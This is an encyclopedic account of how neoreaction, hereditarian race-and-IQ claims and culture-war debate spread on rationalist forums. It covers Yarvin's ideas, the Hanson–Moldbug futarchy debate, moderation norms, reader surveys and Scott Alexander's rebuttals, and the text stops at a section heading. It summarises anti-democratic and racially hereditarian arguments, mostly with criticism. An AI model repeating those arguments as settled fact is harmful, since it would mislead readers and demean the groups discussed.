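# Neoreaction, race-and-IQ debate and culture-war discussion on rationalist forums

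## The forums, the ideas and the rules of discussion

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who gathered in the late 2000s around a few blogs about bias, probability and clear thinking. Many early members believed that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and much of the early thinking about that danger developed on the same blogs. From 2007 on, the blogs and the forums that grew out of them also attracted opponents of democracy, people who believed in genetic differences in intelligence between races, and people who wanted to argue about immigration or gender. Readers there were willing to answer them at length.

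Membership has always been hard to define. In a 2016 definition preserved on the LessWrong wiki, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who became the community's best-known blogger, described the rationalists as people who met through the website LessWrong and who befriend, work with and date one another. In his account, they started with some differences from everyone else, found a rallying flag and then developed a culture, as tribes do. Such a group has no set of beliefs that members must accept, so a definition can't settle whether a particular commenter with far-right views belonged to it.

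### The forums and their owners

The oldest forum is Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main writers. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and filled it with his essays from the older blog, arranged in "sequences" to be read in order. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, LessWrong began to decline around 2013, when Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction and Alexander took most of his writing to his own blog. By 2015 activity was a fraction of its earlier level. A member who goes by Vaniver then took charge as "benevolent dictator for life" and had Oliver Habryka form a team, which relaunched the site in late 2017, and activity recovered. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that also runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California. A reading group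 there was still working through Yudkowsky's sequences in April 2026.

LessWrong is tied to AI safety through Yudkowsky. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI from causing catastrophe, and he wrote the sequences partly to help readers follow his argument about AI. MIRI published them as a book in 2015. Newcomers who came for essays on bias therefore found the AI argument in the same archive, and some acted on it. Alexander (2021) recalled that most of the original crowd left the group blogs around 2012, some to work on AI "to try to save the world" and others for effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and that funds much AI safety work. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA's own discussion site, the EA Forum.

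Alexander started his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 12 February 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Slate Star Codex*. The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020) described an archive of several million words of fiction, book reviews and essays, with at least as many again from commenters. Alexander took the blog down in June 2020 and opened a successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. His readers also argued about race, gender and immigration in a weekly "culture war thread" on the subreddit r/slatestarcodex. In February 2019, the thread moved to a new forum, The Motte.

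### Neoreaction

Neoreaction, or NRx, is an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian current of political thought. The programmer Curtis Yarvin began it in 2007 on his blog, Unqualified Reservations, where he wrote as Mencius Moldbug. He started with a claim about who really governs. In a 2007 passage quoted in Emptywheel's *Yarvin Explains Why He's Writing* (2025), he wrote that journalists and professors belong to "what is essentially one large institution", and gave as evidence how seldom major universities and mainstream journalists quarrel over ideology. He named this institution the Cathedral. Daily Kos' *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022) quotes his short definition of it, "journalism plus academia".

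Yarvin meant the religious name seriously. *OL9* (2008), a chapter of his open letter to progressives on Unqualified Reservations, starts from a 1924 account by the historian Carlton Hayes of a split among American Protestants. "Modernists" were cooperating across denominations on charitable work and caring less and less about doctrine, while "Fundamentalists" resisted them. Yarvin argued that the Modernists dropped God, kept the moral programme and became today's progressives. Because the First Amendment forbids an established religion but not an established secular creed, he thought universities could then spread progressivism with near-official standing. He asked readers to imagine an America in which every progressive in authority had changed places with a fundamentalist, and Harvard and Yale were seminaries. He concluded that anyone who would call that country a theocracy ought to call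 the real one an "atheocracy".

The thought experiment proves less than Yarvin wanted it to. Professors and reporters might agree because they have seen the same evidence, because they come from the same schools and social class, or because dissenters lose their jobs. Only the last explanation looks much like a church, and swapping the two sides does not help show which explanation is right.

His remedy was to abolish voting. An early passage that Econlib quotes calls democracy "an ineffective and destructive system of government" and describes elections as symbolic violence, a way to decide a battle by counting the troops. Moldbug (2008), in *Patchwork*, proposed to replace existing states with many small territories, each a sovereign joint-stock company. Shareholders would own the territory and appoint a chief executive with full power over it, and cryptographic locks on its weapons would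 let them dismiss an executive who refused to go. Residents would have no vote but could leave, so a badly run territory would lose people, and therefore revenue, to better ones. Smith and Burrows (2021), in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, call these units "gov-corps" and group the scheme with seasteading, the founding of new communities at sea. Yarvin kept to the corporate model. In a story he published in early 2021, which The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* recounts, a people in revolt finds its new monarch in the private sector.

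Looking back after ten years in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander complained that Yarvin never explained what would happen if the dictators were evil, or how the patchwork fitted with his other plan, for a single American king. The first complaint is fundamental, because exit protects people only if the ruler lets them leave and somebody else will take them in. A ruler with absolute power and no neighbour strong enough to object has little reason to let them go.

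### Hereditarianism and "human biodiversity"

In these debates, hereditarianism is the claim that average differences in measured intelligence between racial or national groups are partly genetic. Many of its online supporters call their views "human biodiversity", or HBD, a label the journalist Steve Sailer gave to an email discussion group in the late 1990s.

People often confuse the claim with two others, neither of which implies it: that average test scores differ between groups, and that genes account for part of the variation in intelligence among individuals. The biologist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with a bag of mixed seed, one handful sown in good soil and another in poor soil. Within each plot, the differences in height come from the seeds' genes, but the gap between the plots comes entirely from the soil. Whether the gaps between human groups have the same explanation is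 an empirical dispute, and someone can accept everything known about heritability within a population and take either side.

Yarvin brought hereditarianism into neoreaction in the same 2008 chapter. His example was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had lost his post at a research laboratory in 2007 after remarks about the intelligence of Africans. In an interview with the Harvard scholar Henry Louis Gates, Watson retreated to saying "we don't know" whether populations are equally intelligent. Yarvin argued that this concession was enough to discredit the Cathedral, because its universities and newspapers taught that we do know they are, and ruined people who doubted it. He then made the much stronger claim that, by ordinary standards of proof, the answer had been obvious for at least thirty years, but he cited no data for it. He also predicted that newspapers would never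 report proof of genetic differences, because the required standard would keep rising. A reader who accepts this prediction has a reason to discount expert disagreement with hereditarianism in advance, as a product of the Cathedral.

Sources disagree about how central race and IQ were to neoreaction. The Wikipedia article *Dark Enlightenment*, named after another term for the movement, describes neoreactionaries as advocates of scientific racism, while Alexander wrote in his retrospective only that neoreaction "sometimes" flirted with racism or theocracy. Yarvin called belief in equal group intelligence the Cathedral's "central keep", which suggests that the subject was central at least for him. Still, a person can hold hereditarian views and be committed to democracy, or support monarchy without having any opinion about IQ.

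### Charity, steelmen and the comment rule

Under open-discussion norms, people judge a claim by its argument and evidence, and exclude speakers for their conduct rather than their opinions. Alexander announced one such norm in his first post on Slate Star Codex, which summed up the blog's ethos as "charity over absurdity". If an opponent's belief looks too stupid for anyone to hold, he advised, readers should first suspect that they have misunderstood it. Rationalists also prize "steelmanning", the opposite of attacking a straw man, in which a critic restates a view in its strongest form before answering it. That form may be stronger than any its holders have offered. Steelmanning guards against easy victories over weak arguments, but the critic may end up debating a position that no actual opponent holds, and crediting the opponent with the critic's own good sense.

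Yudkowsky supplied the theory behind judging the argument and not the arguer, in a 2007 essay with the title *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Suppose an expert and a layman give the same argument for a claim. Once a listener has fully taken in the argument, Yudkowsky reasoned, the speaker's identity should add almost nothing:

P(claim | argument, speaker) ≈ P(claim | argument)

He allowed that a speaker's reliability is still evidence when listeners cannot check every step themselves. This exception covers much of the hereditarian literature, since few blog readers can audit a twin study or the sampling behind a country's average test score. Chris Leong's 2018 LessWrong post *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* named a related habit. "Decouplers" want to assess a claim apart from its possible implications, while "contextualizers" think a speaker has to answer for them too.

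In 2014 Alexander wrote a rule for comments that remained in use after the blog ended. It now appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Comments / Register Of Bans*, and *The Comment Policy Is “Victorian Sufi Buddha Lite”* proposes the same text for the Progress Forum. A comment must pass at least two of three tests: is it true, is it necessary, is it kind? An angry or sarcastic comment has to be both true and necessary. A remark of no great relevance has to be true and kind. Anything controversial or speculative, where nobody can be sure of the truth, has to be kind and necessary. Alexander explains that a comment is "kind" if the commenter does not rush to insult people who disagree, and "necessary" if it is on topic and contributes more than the harm it is likely to do by starting a fight.

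A commenter might argue, politely and with citations, that one race is on average less intelligent than another. This comment counts as kind because the definition requires kindness only toward the other side of the argument, not toward the people being discussed. Whether the comment is allowed then depends on whether the blog's owner considers it "necessary".

Alexander acknowledged that people could be banned for their opinions. He wrote that society punishes people who break its taboos and any forum that lets them speak. He would err on the side of protecting minority opinions, but he reserved the right to ban someone who kept saying "very taboo things" without careful phrasing, if the damage to the blog's reputation far outweighed the value of the discussion. He suggested private email for such conversations. This clause fits poorly with the rest of the policy, since it could apply to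 a true statement as easily as a false one. Bans were also at Alexander's personal discretion. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* observed that Slate Star Codex openly ran on a "Reign of Terror" policy, though with a public register of every warning and ban.

### Keeping politics out, and keeping fools out

Two other norms limited this openness. On 18 February 2007, Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on Overcoming Bias. He argued that humans evolved in small groups where the losing side of a political argument could end up dead, so people treat arguments as soldiers, backing every argument for their own side and attacking every argument for the other. He gave the example of an AI textbook puzzle about whether Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. He thought the puzzle didn't need a Republican, and that including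 one could only distract or repel some students. He advised people writing about rationality to avoid contemporary politics or, if they needed a political example, to use Louis XVI.

Yudkowsky's advice was narrower than its reputation. He added that he was not asking anyone to be apolitical, only to skip gratuitous digs at a political party. Some LessWrong members took "politics" to mean partisan loyalty and considered political principles still open for discussion. On that reading, neoreaction was permitted, since Yarvin attacked democracy itself and wrote about the Stuart kings. A hereditarian can likewise say that the subject is genetics. Slate Star Codex handled the problem by setting different rules for different places. In *Open Thread 138* (2019), Alexander asked commenters to avoid "hot-button political and social topics", then pointed them to the subreddit and a chat server as other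 places to talk.

Yudkowsky's *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, posted on LessWrong in April 2009, is the community's main argument for excluding people. It describes how a fool joins an intelligent discussion and makes it a little worse, so some of the best members, who have other places to go, leave. More fools then arrive and start talking to one another. The moderators hold back because exclusion feels like censorship and one fool seems tolerable. Yudkowsky thought academics could safely abhor censorship because tuition fees and grades already kept fools out of their discussions. Online forums lack those barriers, and unhappy members can always leave. He told moderators to act early and ordinary readers to downvote comments that seemed poor, even when they worried that they merely disliked the conclusion. He guessed that nine times out of ten the comment really was bad. LessWrong's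 moderators were still citing the essay to defend their bans in 2025. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Discourse Norms*, however, had more often seen communities spoiled by members voting down disagreement and moderators favouring their friends.

Yudkowsky's target was low-quality contributions. He wrote that the worst case is a fool just articulate enough that other members feel obliged to reply. His advice conflicts with the norm of charity, under which members owe a reply to nearly anyone who presents an orderly argument. A well-read neoreactionary who cites sources is not obviously a fool. The Motte later wrote the permissive side of this into its rules. Its *What is this place?* requires members to provide evidence in proportion to how inflammatory a claim is and forbids them from trying to "enforce ideological conformity".

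Alexander described where such rules could lead in a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex. He used Yarvin's patchwork as a model of the internet, treating each site as a small corporate state whose owner has absolute power and whose citizens can leave. Reddit had just cracked down on some of its nastier groups, and some users were moving to Voat, a rival whose owner promised to remove only illegal material. Voat drew few ordinary Reddit users but a very large share of Reddit's "witches", Alexander's word for everyone from mild dissenters to hate groups. He concluded that a site that promises an end to witch hunts will attract "more than its share of witches".

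People whose opinions get them banned elsewhere have fewer places to go, so they will be over-represented on forums that don't ban people for their opinions, even if the host doesn't sympathize with them. Voat had almost no rules of conduct, and the people it attracted this way included harassers. LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, however, had plenty of rules, and the people who tested them were often courteous and wrote long, careful comments. These two sites raise the question of what happens to a forum that excludes bad conduct but not repugnant conclusions.

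## How neoreaction reached LessWrong, and how many readers held it, 2007–2012

Curtis Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias as "Mencius" from 2007, the year he began his own blog, and the two sites soon shared readers. In August 2007 a commenter at Econlib (2007) said he had stopped reading Overcoming Bias because it had become an echo chamber. He linked to a writer he thought was better at overcoming bias and "willing to make mistakes and be wrong". Another commenter's reply shows that this writer was Yarvin, who blogged as Moldbug. A third commenter suspected that he had really left because people at Overcoming Bias dismissed his case for psychic powers.

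### The dispute over futarchy

Yarvin's main argument with the site's founders was about futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal for government by prediction market. Under futarchy, voters or their representatives choose a measure of national welfare, W, and betting markets choose the policies. For a proposed policy A, traders bet on W in two separate markets. Bets in one count only if the government adopts A, and bets in the other only if it doesn't. The government adopts the policy when traders expect more welfare with it than without it:

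E(W | A) > E(W | not A)

A pair like this is a decision market. An ordinary prediction market forecasts an event but doesn't settle what anyone will do.

Yarvin accepted prediction markets but attacked decision markets in a 7,400-word critique. Hanson answered it passage by passage in *Reply to Moldbug*, calling it confused and rambling but crediting its author with "passion and potential". Yarvin had argued that a market produces a number even when nobody knows anything. He gave the example of people betting on the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which no one has ever seen. Hanson replied that traders can be asked for a whole range of probabilities, and will give a wide one if they know nothing. Yarvin also thought GDP was far too unpredictable to estimate what a single policy would add to it. Hanson pointed out that people make such judgments all the time, as when someone with no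 idea when he will die still expects to live a little longer if he exercises. After nearly every point, Hanson asked how it counted against decision markets without counting equally against the prediction markets that Yarvin liked.

Yarvin's best answer to that question was manipulation, because a market used to make decisions gives people a reason to bet dishonestly. If a player would gain X dollars from the government adopting a policy, and expects to lose Y dollars on the bets needed to move the price far enough for that to happen, manipulation is profitable whenever X is greater than Y.

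*Debate is raging between Robin Hanson and the futarchy critics* dates the two men's in-person debate to Saturday, 16 January 2010. Yarvin, writing as Moldbug (2010) in *The Hanson-Moldbug debate*, called it his first public appearance since a school quiz show in the mid-1980s. By Yarvin's account, Hanson answered the manipulation problem with a theoretical model, experiments on undergraduates and examples of real markets in which manipulation had failed. Yarvin wanted proof that Y exceeds X in every market. He compared government to an airliner and said that, as an engineer, he would want two or three independent proofs of its safety.

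In *My Moldbug Debate*, Hanson applied the same standard to Yarvin's own plan. Hanson had suggested starting with small markets, such as whether a company should fire its chief executive, and trusting them more as they built up a record. He reported that no such record would persuade Yarvin. Yet Yarvin was sure that absolute rulers of city-sized states would govern best, let people emigrate and never take a manipulator's money, though no data from the past century could test that belief. "What more can one say to such a person?" Hanson asked. One commenter objected that faults in Yarvin's system were no defense of futarchy, and cited Monaco and Singapore as places where something like Yarvin's system had worked.

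The commenter's logic was right, but Hanson had found a real double standard. Anyone who stood to gain money from a decision could offer part of it to the chief executive of one of Yarvin's corporate states, and Yarvin had no proof that the bribe would fail. The debate also gave Yarvin, who blogged under the pseudonym Moldbug, a public hearing from an economics professor. When a LessWrong user later asked why people there kept recommending Moldbug, one person replied that Hanson had debated him and, as they remembered it, linked to him several times.

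### Reactionaries on LessWrong

Many of the other replies to that user were hostile. Yudkowsky said that politics had "mindkilled" Moldbug and that he could not separate how things ought to be from how they are. Several readers complained that Moldbug took thousands of words to reach a point. One checked his history of American race relations and noted that the courts had begun ruling for civil rights in 1917, decades before the events he built his case on. Others doubted that an absolute ruler would let his subjects leave. Moldbug's defenders mostly claimed less than he did. One said they had learned from him only that undemocratic systems "can make sense", and that the main benefit was a more cosmopolitan view of politics.

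LessWrong had few committed reactionaries. One user, looking back later, named three regulars, all of whom last commented in 2012. Scott Alexander published his first long essay on neoreaction in March 2013, so he can't have introduced the subject to LessWrong, though some members assumed he had. Another user could think of only two loud "Moldbuggians", one of whom never mentioned Moldbug by name. This user suggested that they seemed more numerous because most people take the goodness of democracy for granted, so anyone who questions it appears to drag politics into an unrelated thread, while he thinks he is just correcting a premise.

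Some members hinted at opinions they could not safely voice. One commenter said a regular believed his own views were so heretical that any society would turn on him. The regular demanded a citation and added that such garbled retellings were another reason for caution. Another user was annoyed enough to write a post titled "I've had it with those dark rumours about our culture rigorously suppressing opinions". The annoyance is understandable, because forum members can't test a claim that somebody only hints at, so it keeps the appeal of a forbidden truth without having to face objections.

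Several of the neoreactionaries decided to leave LessWrong, and some regrouped at More Right, a blog whose name plays on LessWrong's. They included Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits) who had once worked for Yudkowsky's institute. His employment there is the closest personal tie between neoreaction and the institute, which was at the centre of early AI safety, but it does not show that the institute shared his politics.

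TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported that neoreactionaries occasionally turned up on LessWrong and Hacker News to hold "cryptic conversations" about Moldbug and the Cathedral. The old LessWrong thread about Moldbug's popularity had reached the first page of Google's results for his name. Yudkowsky added a correction at the top of the thread, saying that Moldbug was not popular there, that only 2.5% of respondents to the 2012 reader survey were reactionaries, and that he could not remember anyone else discussing Moldbug on the site in the past year or so. He blamed sloppy or agenda-driven journalists for the contrary impression.

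TechCrunch's "occasionally" and Yudkowsky's 2.5% are compatible, but people still argue over which to stress. *Reliable Sources*, an essay about the Wikipedia editor David Gerard, describes rationalists and neoreactionaries as distinct groups that didn't much like each other. One reader replied that the essay understated the link between them.

### Why the two groups overlapped

Some members doubted the overlap needed explaining. One guessed that LessWrong shared about as many members with neoreaction as with the hobby of inventing languages, since only so many Americans will join groups that do complicated things with words online. Yudkowsky thought any overrepresentation of neoreactionaries relative to the general population was a founder effect. Moldbug had commented on Overcoming Bias before LessWrong split off from it, and had brought some of his audience along.

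Other participants believed that the two groups reasoned from similar premises. One wrote that LessWrong readers learn to suspect that the social consensus is mad, to work through hard subjects in detail, and to see understanding intelligence as crucial to the future. If they then read about human intelligence, they soon reach claims that, in this commenter's experience, only neoreactionaries discussed openly. At least one reader described a similar experience. *The Blank Slate* and *The Bell Curve* had convinced this reader of hereditarianism, but nobody nearby would discuss it sensibly. Then someone on LessWrong linked to Moldbug, who offered an explanation for why the subject was taboo. The reader entertained Moldbug's patchwork idea for a while, then gave it up.

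In that case, readers accepted hereditarianism first, and neoreaction gave them a theory of why other people rejected it. Distrust of consensus alone would not have led them to either belief in particular, since someone who suspects that everyone is wrong about politics could just as easily become a communist.

Another commenter pointed to a shared wariness of democracy. People who worried about AI feared that competition among many independent actors would lead to disaster, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a similar argument in 2004. According to the commenter, neoreactionaries saw elections as the same kind of failure to coordinate. The parallel fits Yarvin's plan to give America a single king, but it fits his patchwork poorly because the patchwork would add many sovereign competitors to the world.

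The two founders also wrote in similar ways. One commenter joked that LessWrong attracts people who enjoy "a Big Philosophical System" set out in long blog posts over several years, and both Yudkowsky and Yarvin had produced one. Another member accused both of using a preacher's method of first demolishing what readers take for granted and then offering salvation. A reader of Yarvin's open letter to progressives found the demolition very convincing but thought what Yarvin proposed instead had "very little real justification".

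Neoreaction also drew attention because people enjoyed arguing about it. One user called a plea for racially stratified monarchy "catnip" on LessWrong, because most communities could not hold the debate, and resolved to post no more than one comment a month about it. Another had upvoted a neoreactionary's account of his beliefs for its clarity while rejecting his politics, and warned that outsiders could mistake such votes for support. Style and novelty therefore explain the attention neoreaction got on LessWrong better than they explain why anyone agreed with it.

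People in these discussions cite the norm against politics mainly as a reason for leaving LessWrong. A sympathizer wrote that neoreactionaries had left because the site was a poor place for anything politically incorrect. The sympathizer thought "politics is the mind-killer" helped social cohesion but hurt reasoning, since politics corrupts so many of the beliefs people start from. The long threads about Moldbug suggest that nobody enforced the norm very strictly, but people with a political cause may still tire of a forum where others regard their cause as a distraction.

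Another member worried that calm discussion of sensitive subjects was driving away the people those subjects affected, or keeping them from joining, and that LessWrong risked becoming an echo chamber of members whom the problems did not hurt. Eight of the 1,195 respondents to the 2012 survey were black. The figure doesn't establish whether the discussions kept black people away, because LessWrong also recruited heavily from computing and mathematics. But it does mean that hardly any black people took part when members debated the intelligence of black people.

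### What the surveys counted

Alexander ran the early LessWrong surveys, beginning in 2009, and later surveyed the readers of his own blog. The table draws on *2012 Survey Results*, the 2013 survey, *2014 Survey Results*, *SSC Survey 2017 Results* and *2022 Survey Results*. A dash marks a figure missing from the published summaries used here.

| Survey | Responses | Reactionaries | Mean view of human biodiversity (1 to 5) |
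|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2012 | 1,195 | 30 chose "reactionary" (2.5%); 19 wrote "Moldbuggian" (1.6%) | – |
| LessWrong 2013 | 1,636 | 40 "reactionary" (2.4%) | 2.7 |
| LessWrong 2014 | 1,503 | 29 "neoreactionary" (1.9%) | 2.93 |
| Slate Star Codex 2017 | about 5,500 | – | 2.7 |
| LessWrong 2022 | 186 | 3 "reactionary" (1.8%) | – |

Yudkowsky gave 2.5% as the share who identified as "reactionary" or "Moldbuggian", but the two labels came from separate questions. The total was 30 people (2.5%) if everyone who wrote "Moldbuggian" had also chosen "reactionary", and 49 (4.1%) if nobody had. Either way the group was small. On the same survey, 22 people chose "communist". "Futarchist" was written in by 29 people and "Moldbuggian" by 19, so Hanson's side of the 2010 debate had more followers on LessWrong than Yarvin's. When asked to choose among five broad political positions, nearly two thirds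 of respondents called themselves liberal or socialist, 30% libertarian and 3% conservative.

The later figures weakly support the founder effect. The share of respondents who had been around since the Overcoming Bias days fell from 22.4% in 2012 to 14.0% in 2014, and the share of reactionaries also fell. But each sample had so few reactionaries that chance alone could explain the drop in their share.

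Human biodiversity (HBD) had far more support than neoreaction. LessWrong's 2014 mean of 2.93 was just below the midpoint of the scale, but answers varied widely. The upper quartile was 4, so at least a quarter of the 1,321 people who answered chose 4 or 5. By this measure, HBD sympathizers outnumbered neoreactionaries on LessWrong by more than ten to one. Yudkowsky's correction was about Moldbug and did not address this much larger group. In the 2020 Slate Star Codex survey, 20.8% of readers chose 4 and 8.7% chose 5.

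Respondents who favoured HBD tended to view feminism less favourably (a correlation of -0.36 in 2014), as well as social justice (-0.34) and immigration (-0.26). Squaring the first figure shows that views on feminism account for about 13% of the variation in views on HBD, so many respondents could have approved of both.

It is less clear what those people were approving of. Respondents to one LessWrong survey gave their opinion of human biodiversity (HBD) "as you understand the term". The survey described HBD as essentially the belief in important genetic differences between populations, which would scientifically justify ideas "generally considered racist", such as racial differences in average intelligence. By 2020, the example in the Slate Star Codex survey had become the belief that races differ genetically "in socially relevant ways", according to Sempere (2023), who charted the answers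 of 993 effective altruists. One critic of that wording could agree with it just because sickle-cell disease is more common among people of African descent. The scale also changed, from how favourable people were to an idea in 2013 to how far they believed in it or agreed with it in 2014. That change alone may explain the rise from 2.7 to 2.93.

The respondents in all of these samples chose to take part. Alexander doubted the 2012 sample at the time because he knew people whose lives revolved around the community and who had never taken the survey. Nearly half of the respondents were lurkers who had never posted a comment, and only 102 had written for the main section of the site. A lurker's answer counted as much as that of a member who wrote long essays every week, so a survey could describe the readership correctly and still give a poor idea of what a visitor would read.

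The 2017 survey of Slate Star Codex readers allows a rough check. On a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), readers who never commented averaged 4.5, while the 45 who commented many times a week averaged 6.3. Alexander still guessed that liberal comments slightly outnumbered conservative ones, because the frequent commenters were so few. But 45 people commenting that often can write a large share of the comments. On average, readers rated the comment section as exactly balanced and guessed that 35% of their fellow readers were right-wing, when the true figure was 32%.

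LessWrong may have had a similar gap between its readers' views and the arguments posted there. A commenter in the discussion *Why I'm not on the Rationalist Masterlist* concluded that most people who posted on the site had conventionally liberal views on social issues, but that many stayed out of the recurring fights, perhaps because they did not feel strongly, preferred to talk about logic or the future, or wrongly expected other members to vote them down. Another participant suggested that they stayed out because they had absorbed their liberalism from the people around them and had no good arguments for it.

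The newest surveys add little on neoreaction. LessWrong's 2022 survey had only 186 respondents, so one more reactionary would have raised the share by about half a percentage point, and there was a mistake in setting up the politics question. Alexander's 2025 survey for Astral Codex Ten drew 5,975 people, but *ACX Survey Results 2025* omits some political questions from the public data to protect their anonymity. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares those respondents with the American public. The organiser of LessWrong's recent censuses, who wrote the comparison, mostly disregards the differences between the two readerships and treats either as representative of the rationalist community. The difference matters for neoreaction, because in a breakdown of one Astral Codex Ten survey, where nearly 70% of all respondents placed themselves on the left, those who identified with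 LessWrong were less conservative and less neoreactionary than the rest.

### Did rationalists move right?

LessWrong members discussed this question in 2025 and 2026. In *jenn's Shortform*, jenn proposed that the community had always attracted people who get unusually irritated when the dominant culture endorses a bad argument. In jenn's account, the bad arguments around 2010 came from Christians who defended intelligent design or condemned homosexuality, so the community attracted internet atheists. Newcomers now mostly encounter crude versions of social-justice claims and arrive annoyed with the left. jenn found the theory consoling because it meant the new people resembled the old ones in the ways that mattered most.

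Another member doubted that any shift had happened, because the share of liberals looked steady in the LessWrong surveys. jenn then withdrew the phrase "becoming right wing" as a strong overstatement, and argued instead that the community had moved slightly to the right but was still very progressive. As evidence, jenn listed more links to right-wing figures such as Richard Hanania and the pseudonymous writer Cremieux, a growing silence around some left-coded topics, more distrust of government, and an enthusiasm for raising birth rates that seemed to reopen arguments over abortion and gay acceptance. The sceptic answered that LessWrong had discussed Moldbug years earlier, that there had "always been an undercurrent" of talk about race and IQ, and that the typical rationalist already leaned libertarian a decade earlier.

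jenn asked whether the right-wing share could have gone from 15% to 20% in ten years. The sceptic thought a change that small could easily be chance and did not cry out for an explanation. LessWrong's own surveys could hardly settle the matter. Between a sample of 1,503 in 2014 and one of 186 in 2022, the margin of error on such a change is about six percentage points, so a real shift of five could go undetected.

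Another commenter in the thread suggested that the left had become rationalists' "outgroup", the rivals they meet at work and among friends, while the right was a "fargroup", too distant to annoy them. This commenter remembered LessWrong posts expressing worry about cancellation by the left, but none about cancellation by the right. A member who knew the community well agreed that it had grown more hostile to the left over the decade, but had seen few people join the right and guessed that fewer voted Republican than before. A survey question about party or ideology would miss this kind of change, because someone can grow more sympathetic to hereditarian writers and complain only about the left while still voting for Democrats.

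## Rebuttals, disavowals and the move to Slate Star Codex, 2013–2016

In 2013, Scott Alexander wrote both a sympathetic summary of neoreaction and one of the most-linked rebuttals of it. The summary, *Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell*, appeared on Slate Star Codex on 3 March, less than three weeks after the blog opened. The rebuttal followed in October and was about 30,000 words long.

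### The sympathetic summary

In the summary, Alexander made the reactionaries' case for them, as a steelman. One argument was that the dissenters a society celebrates mostly agree with the direction in which it is already moving, and that its freedom of speech doesn't extend to people who question that direction. According to this argument, Western societies have moved left for several hundred years, from the divine right of kings through constitutional monarchy to social democracy. In this account, a critic who urges them to move left faster wins praise as a bold iconoclast and perhaps a professorship, while one who wants to go back, by ending women's suffrage or restoring segregation, loses a job and most friends.

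The pattern has exceptions. In the 1950s, American employers and universities fired communists for wanting to go left too fast. Even where the pattern holds, it doesn't show that going back would be an improvement, because people also shun proposals they think are cruel. One reader disputed the summary's account of a steady slide to the left, counting six swings between republics and despotism since about 2000 BC.

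Four days later, in *We Wrestle Not With Flesh And Blood, But Against Powers And Principalities* (2013), Alexander explained such long drifts by arguing that the largest political changes had always come from technology. For example, he attributed the shift from egalitarian bands to the divine monarchies of the Bronze Age mostly to farming. If he was right, professors and journalists did not cause the retreat from monarchy, and breaking their influence would not reverse it. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion said that some reactionaries accepted a version of this argument. The participant could not recall any who wanted to roll technology back, since none thought it feasible, which would leave them no way to reverse the changes they opposed.

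Reactionaries recognized their views in the summary. One sympathetic blogger said Alexander had passed the "ideological Turing test", which a writer passes by stating opponents' views as convincingly as a believer would. Alexander came to worry that he had presented their case too well. In *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), he wrote that the summary had stressed arguments he found strong, and in some cases correct, rather than the ones reactionaries believed or cared about most.

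### What the FAQ disputed

Alexander therefore gave up steelmanning in the FAQ and answered claims that reactionaries had actually made. He took most of them from the bloggers Curtis Yarvin, whom he called "exceptionally far-thinking and knowledgeable", and Michael Anissimov of More Right, who was easier to respond to because he stated his theories plainly and named his evidence.

Anissimov had written that modern society was in severe decline and listed crime, suicide, debt and unhappiness among the symptoms. Since reactionaries date the advance of progressivism at least to the French Revolution and see it in every Western country, Alexander required evidence of long declines in many countries rather than one bad decade in one of them. Neither suicide nor happiness showed this pattern. The American suicide rate had dropped about 20% between 1960 and 2002, the British rate had peaked in 1905,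 and happiness had risen in 19 of the 26 countries with long records. He granted that most of his figures started after 1950 and that traditional rural societies probably did better on some measures, including suicide.

Crime was a harder case. Anissimov had a graph showing "indictable offences" in Britain rising steeply in the twentieth century, and Yarvin liked to quote an English author of the 1870s who thought life and property had never been so secure in any nation. Alexander objected that recorded offences rise when police record more of them and when Parliament redefines crimes or creates new ones. Recorded larceny fell by two thirds in 1855 because Parliament had raised the value a thief had to steal for the offence to count. He proposed counting murders, which police rarely miss and lawmakers rarely redefine. Victorian England had between 1 and 2 killings a year per 100,000 people,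 and modern Britain had 1.2. Not all Victorians felt safe, either. Panics over "garrotting", or street robbery by strangling, swept the country in 1856 and 1862, and one advertiser offered gentlemen a spiked steel collar.

The best reactionary answer to Alexander's essay *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) came from a commenter called James James, under a post of the same title on the blog Isegoria. He argued that murder figures mislead because doctors now save people who would once have died. He cited an estimate, published in 2002, that American murder rates would be up to five times higher without the medical advances of the previous forty years. Applied to Britain, a fivefold increase would raise the modern rate from about 1.2 to 6 per 100,000, well above anything in the Victorian record. Alexander had anticipated the point and replied that aggravated assaults in America had more than halved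 in twenty years. James James called this weak because the claim was that crime had been lowest between about 1880 and 1910, which a fall since the 1990s would not refute.

He was right about that, and Alexander's own source supports him. The historian whom Alexander quoted put the English homicide rate at rarely more than 1 per 100,000 by the end of the 1880s, and lower still after 1900, so the modern figure is slightly above the low that James James had in mind even before any correction for medicine. The correction is shakier, because it depends on comparing murders with recorded assaults. If victims report more assaults than they used to, doctors will appear to be saving more lives than they are. The larger problem for the reactionaries' theory is that English killings became rarer while England was becoming more democratic. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in 1867 and to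 many more in 1884.

Alexander thought reactionaries cared so much about crime because much of their case depended on it. In his account, they argued that progressives had "legitimized minorities", that minorities caused crime, and that crime was destroying society. James James asked instead why progressives were so keen to deny that crime was high, when anyone with a way to reduce it ought to use it. He proposed copying the Victorians, though he added that a population's genetics and culture also mattered.

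### Were monarchies more stable?

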